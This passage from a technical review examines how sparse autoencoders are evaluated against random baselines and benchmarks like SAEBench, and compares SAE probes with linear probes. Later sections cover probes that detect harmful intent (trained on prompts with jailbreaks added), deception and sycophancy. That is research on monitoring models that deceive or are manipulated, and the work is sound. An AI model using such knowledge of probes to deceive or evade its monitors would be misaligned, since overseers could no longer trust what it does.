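In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained model and all three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also closer to the trained model's in the random versions than in the control, where it was often far lower. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

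The small models were a partial exception. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that each latent in a small SAE has to cover more of the input, which makes it harder to describe. The SAE sizes are consistent with this. The SAE for Pythia-70M has about 33,000 latents (512 × 64), fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000, enough for several per token.

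The result doesn't seem to depend on how Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs. They got similar results with ten times as much training data on two of the models, and with different widths and values of k on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B they tried a tiny SAE, with only two latents per activation dimension and four active at a time. Its reconstructions were much worse but its interpretability scores hardly changed, so those scores are a poor guide to which SAE to use.

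The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title limits the criticism to the scores, as the paper does. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show whether SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one.

They did find a difference with another measure, the entropy of a latent's tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. Then

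$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way.

High entropy alone is not a sign of learned features, since the control had high entropy at every layer. Its latents fired on assorted tokens that no description could explain. The trained models differed in having latents with both high entropy and a high score, which fired on many different tokens that still fitted one description. In the random models, latents that fired on more kinds of token tended to have worse descriptions. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and say it does not measure abstractness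 directly.

### Why a random network has latents that are easy to describe

A random network gives the token "papers" the same embedding every time and applies the same random weights to it. Attention and the MLPs mix in some information from the surrounding text, but the residual stream carries the embedding forward, so the activations for "papers" stay close together at every layer. An SAE with enough latents can give this cluster its own latent, which is very easy to describe. In the control, "papers" has no fixed embedding, so its activations don't form a cluster that a description could match.

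Heap and colleagues give examples from Pythia-6.9B. One latent in the step-0 model fired on "papers" in a text about sandpaper, in an advertisement for proofreading, and in advice on which documents drivers should carry. Its description listed academic papers, court documents and printed materials. That description gets the concept wrong, but it would probably still do well at fuzzing because it contains the word "papers". A latent in another random version fired on "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the company name Stark Raving Solutions.

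The trained model's latents were better, though not uniformly. One at layer 8 fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development, and seems to represent a concept. But one at layer 0 fired on the word "security", and one at layer 12 had a long, vague description about punctuation.

A small calculation shows why random weights need not destroy sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

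$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same sparse code $z$ describes the new activation, with the columns of $WD$ as the new directions. An SAE trained on activations after multiplication by $W$ can find the same features as one trained on the activations before it, as long as $W$ doesn't map different directions to nearly the same one. Those features would accurately describe structure that was already in the text and its tokens.

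Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a random MLP on artificial data. They compared inputs made of sparse features with inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which have no such structure. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the unstructured ones. After the inputs passed through the random MLP, most of that gap disappeared, and SAEs could reconstruct both kinds of output fairly sparsely. A random MLP may therefore create some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in real transformers.

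An average interpretability score of 0.9 doesn't show whether a dictionary describes anything the model learned, because a list of words in the vocabulary would get the same score. This is true even if the SAEs are working correctly. Heap and colleagues raise the reasonable possibility that they are, since a random network still performs a simple computation, carrying its input's structure forward, and an SAE with single-token features may be describing that computation faithfully.

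### Earlier tests in which training made a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already compared their one-layer transformer with a copy that had random weights, and interpretability scores did distinguish the two. The random copy had latents for single tokens, but they could make little sense of its other latents. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. This fits the results for Pythia-70M, since both models are small.

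In 2024, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained to predict chess games than from random models. Heap and colleagues respond that chess data differ from language. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, so sparse structure lines up with meaning before any network processes the text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so preserving the sparse structure of chess data does little to make a random model's features meaningful.

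There may be a simpler explanation. The chess test had a known answer, the state of the board, which a model has to work out from the list of moves. No token in the list says where every piece stands, so single-token latents would score badly. A latent can get a high interpretability score for any pattern that a language model can put into words, including a single token. If this is right, the two results don't conflict, and a test needs to measure something that the input doesn't state directly.

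### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.
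- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate the latents are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Then they ran four common tests, including explained variance, an automatic interpretability score and k-sparse probing. The interpretability score was the share of correct answers on a half-and-half mixture of texts, so guessing gives 0.5.

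The last test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents changes the model's answers about an entity. The researchers take the latents on "Paris", learn which of them to replace with their values on "Tokyo", and return the result to the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at keeping the language.

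The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

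Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched trained SAEs on every test. The baseline score for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at causal editing. The other two baseline scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which did much worse when the probe could use five latents.

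Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also slightly overstates the result. Korznikov and colleagues made 60 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline on probing and causal editing, across two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of them, even with only three runs per version. But many of the gaps were small. An SAE with random decoder directions, which cannot have learned any feature direction, scored within 0.03 of a trained one on the one-latent probe.

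### Why a random dictionary can do so well

Interpretability scores and probe results depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, not the decoder. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen baselines had encoders trained as usual, so it is not very surprising that their latents fire on recognizable concepts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent had another latent's direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the five-latent probe score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. The causal editing score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two tests don't use the decoder, so changing only the decoder reveals little about whether their scores depend on learned features.

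The gap was wider for the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Some of its latents still looked meaningful, and the one-latent probe reached 0.64. Dictionary size helps explain the probe's score, because the probe picks the best latent for each concept from the whole dictionary. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions has one of about 0.09. That similarity is weak, but for a strong concept, such as the language of a text, it can be enough to beat guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores.

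Reconstruction scores have a similar explanation. An encoder that can choose 160 latents from a long list of random directions can roughly rebuild almost any activation, just as three directions in a plane can be combined to reach any point, whichever way they are rotated. Korznikov and colleagues also found that one ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final value of 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. They suspect, but do not claim to have confirmed, that much of what SAEs learn comes from "lazy training", which makes small adjustments to random directions and discovers few new ones.

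Their main argument for it concerns the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. They calculate that the chance of any starting direction being that close to a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that the directions cannot have aligned with features. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a feature perpendicular to it is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Such a direction is mostly random but has still learned quite a lot, which may be why this baseline explained 0.79 of the variance while the fully frozen decoder explained only 0.57.

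Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by tightening the rule. If a direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that start. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but the causal editing score was still 0.68, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. RAVEL learns which latents to swap, so it may be able to find a useful set in almost any large dictionary with a trained encoder.

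At the other two layers tested, causal editing cannot separate good SAEs from bad ones. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version, trained or random, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one JumpReLU baseline explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 at causal editing, close to the trained SAE's 0.527. The small gaps at these layers are therefore almost no evidence about the SAEs themselves.

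Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE also train all three baselines, with the same data and settings and several random starts, and report the gap on each test separately. This seems like good advice, and for interpretability and probing the frozen encoder seems to be the most important comparison.

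### SAEBench

Most of these tests come from *SAEBench* (2025), a suite that has become the usual way to compare SAE designs. It covers reconstruction, automatic interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, feature absorption and how well an SAE can remove knowledge from a model. It also has two tests that build on the work of Marks and colleagues.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data. For example, every doctor in the data might be a man and everyone else a woman, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. Researchers then set to zero the N latents that differ most between men and women. The score is how much of the accuracy gap between this probe and an unbiased one disappears on balanced test data.

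Targeted probe perturbation trains one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. It finds the N latents whose removal most damages one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others. A high score means that each class has its own latents.

New SAE designs usually improve on old ones by small amounts, and their inventors cite SAEBench scores as evidence. Chanin's audit tested whether the scores are precise and valid enough to show such small improvements. It covered six scores: interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and two kinds of sparse probing. One kind of probing uses 5 datasets, and the other, sae-probes, uses 113 and comes from a study that compared SAEs with ordinary linear probes.

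#### Noise from repeating the same test

Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the choice of examples. Any spread in the results is noise. He then calculated how large a difference between two SAEs must be for a single run of each to detect it. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five repeats, a 95% test requires a difference of 2.78 times $s\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.93 $s$.

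| Score | Mean of five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the threshold is almost as large as the score. The threshold for interpretability assumes a sample of 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues used 200. When Chanin also used 200, the standard deviation was about 0.01, which puts the threshold at 0.04 or more. The gap Korznikov and colleagues found between the soft-frozen and the trained SAE is below that, at 0.02 to 0.03, so their experiment can't show that the trained SAE's latents are easier to interpret or that the two SAEs' latents are equally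 interpretable.

#### Scores that fall as training proceeds

A score for SAE quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points. With N = 500, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training. Targeted probe perturbation fell for every SAE he tested whenever N was 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting of N = 10.

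A check against known features makes it unlikely that scores decline during training because the SAEs really get worse at something. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of varying quality on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with known features, and compared their scores on each test with how well their decoder directions matched the true ones. Targeted probe perturbation had a rank correlation of −0.03 with true quality at N = 10. Spurious correlation removal did well at N = 10, with a correlation of 0.65, but at N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at N = 10, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

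Tests of this type produced the earlier findings that finetuning made ReLU SAEs worse at removing a misleading association and that heavier inner weights made Matryoshka SAEs better at it, so those findings are now less convincing.

#### The most reliable score

Sparse probing tracked true quality best. On concepts that combined several artificial features, its correlation with true quality was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many latents the probe could use. But with 16 latents, probes on nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, so the score barely distinguished SAEs that differed considerably in how well their directions matched the true ones.

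The 113-dataset version was the most reliable test. It had little noise and clearly distinguished the four SAEs with different designs throughout training. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets and a more careful method of fitting the probes.

Even this version could not reliably detect small differences. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested dictionaries, three times each from different random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between the four designs that he could confidently tell from chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of the 113-dataset probe. On many of the remaining measures, a different design scored best for each of the three starts. If researchers train only one SAE of each design and report the best score, the top design will often have won by chance.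 All of these training experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so results may differ for other models.

Chanin also scored an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted to have the same L0 as the real one. It scored below the real SAE on every test, which is somewhat reassuring. But it still scored 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.79 for the real SAE, and 0.74 on the five-latent probe, against 0.86. A reader who assumed that a worthless SAE would score 0.5 would think this one was mediocre but had learned something. Published scores are hard to interpret without a random SAE's scores for comparison.

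### Weighting latents by how often they fire

The usual interpretability score averages over latents picked at random from the dictionary, so a latent that fires on one token in a million counts as much as one that fires on every third token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a March 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that this average can mislead because it doesn't penalise an SAE whose most frequent latents are hard to interpret.

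The natural alternative is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $f_i$ on which it fires:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The sum in the denominator is the L0, so $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the latents active on a typical token. Suppose that 9,900 latents in a dictionary each fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9, and another 100 each fire on a fifth of all tokens and score 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.896, but about 10 of the rare latents and 20 of the frequent ones are active on a typical token, so the weighted average is only 0.63. Anyone using this SAE to explain what the model is doing on a typical token would have no useful description for two thirds of the active latents. A random sample of 200 latents would include about two of the frequent ones, so they would barely affect the ordinary average.

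Weighting better reflects what a user of the dictionary will see. The weighted score would be a bad training target, though, because latents can fire often for good reasons. A commenter on the forum post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which proposes a penalty against such latents, points out that they might be the axes of a multidimensional feature that is present most of the time. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents would raise the interpretability score but make the dictionary a less accurate description of the model.

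*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, examines latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together, as one would expect if each pair describes one quantity that can be positive or negative. Different training runs produced different latents of this kind, but they covered the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their unstable latents. This suggests that the frequent latents reflect something real in the model that single directions describe badly.

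The weighted score also has the opposite problem, because it barely reflects rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has a thousandth of the weight of one that fires once in a thousand. The sensitivity averages of Huang and colleagues had the same problem, and a safety auditor may care most about rare latents. The unweighted average counts them, but a few badly described ones among tens of thousands would not change it noticeably, so the auditor would have to check the rare latents one at a time.

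## Do sparse autoencoders beat linear probes at detecting concepts?

An SAE that beats a random one on every score can still be worse than a simpler tool. For detecting a known concept, that tool is a linear probe on the raw activations, which takes little compute to train once someone has labelled examples. Since 2024, several teams have compared how well probes on SAE latents and probes on raw activations detect the same concepts. The probes on raw activations have usually done as well or better, but researchers disagree about what this implies.

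### Why researchers expected SAE probes to win

An SAE probe, such as a k-sparse probe, starts at a disadvantage to a linear probe on the activation, because the encoder computes the latents from that activation and can lose information but not add any. Few people expected the SAE probe to win when there was plenty of labelled data of the same kind as the test data. Researchers hoped it would win under harder conditions, such as very few examples or test data that differ in kind from the training data (out of distribution, or OOD).

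Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three things that a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds in new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. True signal holds everywhere. More data removes noise but not spurious correlations.

A dense probe, which can use every number in the activation, can easily fit noise and spurious correlations. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A probe limited to 16 latents has much less freedom to do this. If each latent stands for one concept, the probe must base its answer on a few concepts. To recognise harmful requests, it would have to use concepts like violence or danger, and could make little use of formatting specific to one dataset.

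A weakness of this argument is that choosing the 16 latents uses the same labels. Suppose 1,000 latents in a dictionary each fire on a random half of all texts. With ten labelled examples, each latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels by luck, so about one of them will look like a perfect detector. Korznikov and colleagues made a similar point about chance matches when they found that partly random SAEs score fairly well on sparse probing.

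### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including some they expected to be difficult. The tasks include predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used the activation at the last token of each text, when the model has processed everything before it, and worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

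They built each SAE probe in two steps. First they gave every latent a score for how much its average value differed between the two classes:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the positive and negative training examples, and $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent i on example j. They then fitted a logistic regression to the k latents with the highest scores. In a preliminary comparison of Gemma Scope SAEs, width hardly mattered, while a higher L0 and a larger k gave better probes. They therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths, with k set to 16 or 128. They based this choice partly on test scores, which slightly favours the SAE probes.

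The competition was five standard methods applied to the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe
- logistic regression on the activations' main principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

If researchers train many SAE probes and compare the best test result with the baselines, one of the probes may win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by asking whether a person who already has the five baselines would do better with SAE probes as well. They call the test the "quiver of arrows". For each task, the person trains every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training), and only then measures that one method on the test data. The researchers do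 this once without the SAE probes and once with them. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Task | Baseline, validation | SAE probe, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, test | Change from adding the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

On task A, the SAE probe does better on the validation data but worse on the test data, so the person would have been better off without it. On task C, the person never picks the SAE probe, so the result stays the same. The average change over the three tasks is about −0.003.

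In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Scores on the other 99 tasks didn't change, so on those 14 the SAE probes did worse on average than the baselines they replaced. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one is selected because it overfit the validation data. But when they skipped the selection step and compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the baseline still did better.

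### Scarce data, lopsided classes, wrong labels and new kinds of text

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to lose in standard conditions, and designed four harder ones to bring out any advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested scarce data by reducing the training set step by step to as few as two examples, and class imbalance by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In each test, the selection procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 of the datasets, but the average score did not meaningfully improve at any setting. At the smallest training sizes, many methods had a perfect validation score and they broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, so its frequent selection there does not show that it worked well.

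One study tested label noise by flipping up to half of the training labels. Because validation scores are a poor way to choose a probe when the validation labels are also wrong, the study compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents. Logistic regression did better on average, but the SAE probe did better on many individual datasets.

The fourth condition was a change in the kind of text. Probes trained as usual on eight tasks were tested on altered versions of those tasks, for example with the text translated into another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression. This is the most damaging of the four results, because a large part of the case for SAE probes was that concept-level latents would transfer well.

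In one task where transfer failed, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent whose description mentioned living rooms and parlours had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description suggests a latent for a kind of room, but it behaved more like a latent for an English phrase. The training examples could not distinguish between the two because they were all in English.

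The results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs tended to do slightly better at probing on Gemma-2-2B, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels concluded in a forum post about the paper that better reconstruction at a given sparsity had not led to better probes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reran the 113 tasks with a new dictionary method that gives more consistent results between training runs, and found it about as good as the strongest SAEs when a probe could use one or five latents.

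### Pooling over tokens

An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), was more favourable to SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

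Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifiers did best with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value in the prompt instead of its value on the last token. On test prompts written by a language model, max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On a set they label "human", raw activations were slightly ahead. They suggest that max-pooling may overfit to the synthetic prompts, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

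Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from a weak opponent. Max-pooling suits latents, because each latent has a meaning of its own and a high value anywhere in the text is informative. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no such meaning, so its maximum over a text says little. A fairer baseline would learn which tokens to look at. They used an attention-pooled probe:

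$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training fits both the vector $v$, which works like an ordinary linear probe, and the vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets. If a single sentence in a long prompt reveals the prompt's purpose, training can fit $q$ to put most of the weight on that sentence.

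They ran this comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets. SAE probes on the last token won 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token, but only 8.7% of the time when the baselines could also pool over tokens. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 and do not fit a total of 60, so some datasets probably dropped out of the count. The numbers are small, but it is plausible that much of the gain from pooling came from comparing against baselines that could not pool. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

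Gallifant and others also found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same objection, that the SAE probes pooled over tokens and the baselines did not. Gallifant's group also turned each latent into a yes-or-no value, but this made the probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

One of Anthropic's results is stronger evidence for SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues translated their synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64. On these prompts, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations had 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage in their eight altered tasks and did not find it. However, Anthropic's SAE was trained on 90% biology data, so it may have had cleaner latents for the topic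 than a general-purpose SAE would. The result also covers only one topic in a preliminary study, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had eight tasks, though only some involved translation. SAE probes may well transfer better in particular cases, but nobody has shown how to tell in advance which ones.

### Finding faults in a dataset

A second possible advantage of a probe on latents is that a person can interpret it. A dense probe spreads its weights over thousands of coordinates that have no individual meaning, while an SAE probe uses a short list of latents, each with a description and examples of text that activates it.

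Bricken and colleagues used a classifier trained on latents to find a flaw in their own data. One latent with a large weight for "harmless" fired on requests about academic formatting, which have nothing to do with whether a prompt is dangerous. Harmless prompts in their synthetic data happened to contain such requests more often. When they added similar requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations labeled almost all of them harmless. A similar trick found by examining the raw coordinates with the largest weights hardly worked.

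Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in public datasets. On the task of telling ChatGPT's text from text by people, a single latent that fired mostly on full stops had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent, whose description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently because it responded to the length of the text.

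A third case concerned CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the labels were wrong. For example, CoLA counts "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority view contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the latent was clearly more accurate than a logistic regression trained on CoLA. This makes sense, because the SAE never trained on CoLA's labels and so could not learn their mistakes. But over all the sentences, the two had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have been worse on those with correct labels.

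Simpler methods could find the flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression for the ChatGPT task over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The sentences on which the CoLA probe disagreed most confidently with the labels were mostly ungrammatical. Kantamneni and Engels still found it considerably easier to spot the flaws with SAEs, because public tools such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and examples for each latent. They also think their baseline method would miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important influence on the probe, since a dense probe gives a single direction and an SAE probe gives several latents to inspect. They suggest testing this with a benchmark that gives people limited time to diagnose a dataset.

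### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes on a single safety task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt whether or not the model complies. They worked at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The OOD data came from other sources, including AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Smith and colleagues also made both sets harder. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply, to some harmful prompts, and added instructions to others that made the request innocuous, such as asking only for the number of words in it. The jailbreaks and harmless instructions in the OOD data differed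 from those in the training data. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 OOD prompts.

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues were surprised that it did so well on a task that seemed complex.

The best single latent from the Gemma Scope SAE did much worse than the dense probe and could not even fit the probe's training data. The team suspected that the SAE lacked latents for chat because it had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. Training it further on real conversations closed about half the gap. Training a new SAE only on chat data did about as well, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

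Using several latents closed most of the remaining gap. With about 20, the SAE probe fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The dense probe did almost as well on the OOD prompts as on the new prompts of the same kind. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the SAE probe would generalize better than the dense probe.

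They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe isn't limited to a set number of latents, so it shows what the SAE as a whole preserves. The table gives its loss in AUROC relative to the probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
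| After more training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. But the loss on prompts like the training ones was tiny, so the reconstruction kept enough information to solve the original task. The SAE may have dropped the part of the signal that transfers to OOD prompts, or it may have kept that part while the probe, which had only the training prompts to learn from, relied on something else. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

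The team cleaned the training data in a way that favoured the dense probe. Before the final tests, they inspected the latents that best separated the two training sets and noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They normalised this and similar differences. Without this cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and transferred less well. The team adds that Kantamneni and colleagues' methods could probably have found the same problems without an SAE.

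This experiment agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' results, which is good evidence, but the two projects were not entirely independent because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these findings and others' negative results on steering and unlearning.

### Deception, sycophancy and other concepts

Other groups have compared the two kinds of probe on different concepts, mostly with similar results. In early 2025, Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception (cited by Smith and colleagues).

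*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tested deception detection, using Gemma-2-27B and a dataset that covers several types of lie. On most datasets and with most probing methods, probes on SAE latents did slightly worse than probes on the activations or matched them. The main exception was a set of prompts that involve pressure to cause harm, where some SAE probes did better, perhaps because the latents helped separate deception from other safety-related signals. The comparison used a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

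*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on two sizes of Gemma-2. The SAE probe was less accurate than the dense probe but easier to interpret, because a few latents had large weights and nearly all the others had weights close to zero, whereas the dense probe's weights were all small. Bricken and colleagues described the same tradeoff two years earlier.

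*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested whether classifiers of malicious prompts still work on datasets left out of their training data. SAE latents were also prone to shortcuts, meaning cues that reveal which dataset a prompt comes from but not whether it is malicious. This is further evidence against the idea that a dictionary of concepts protects a classifier from spurious correlations. A latent can represent a real concept, such as a question mark, and still be a spurious cue for the task.

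Linear probes also beat small combinations of SAE latents on images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 of 0.998 on a small set of photographs, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The classifier made more use of the labels and was scored on its training data, so the true gap is probably smaller.

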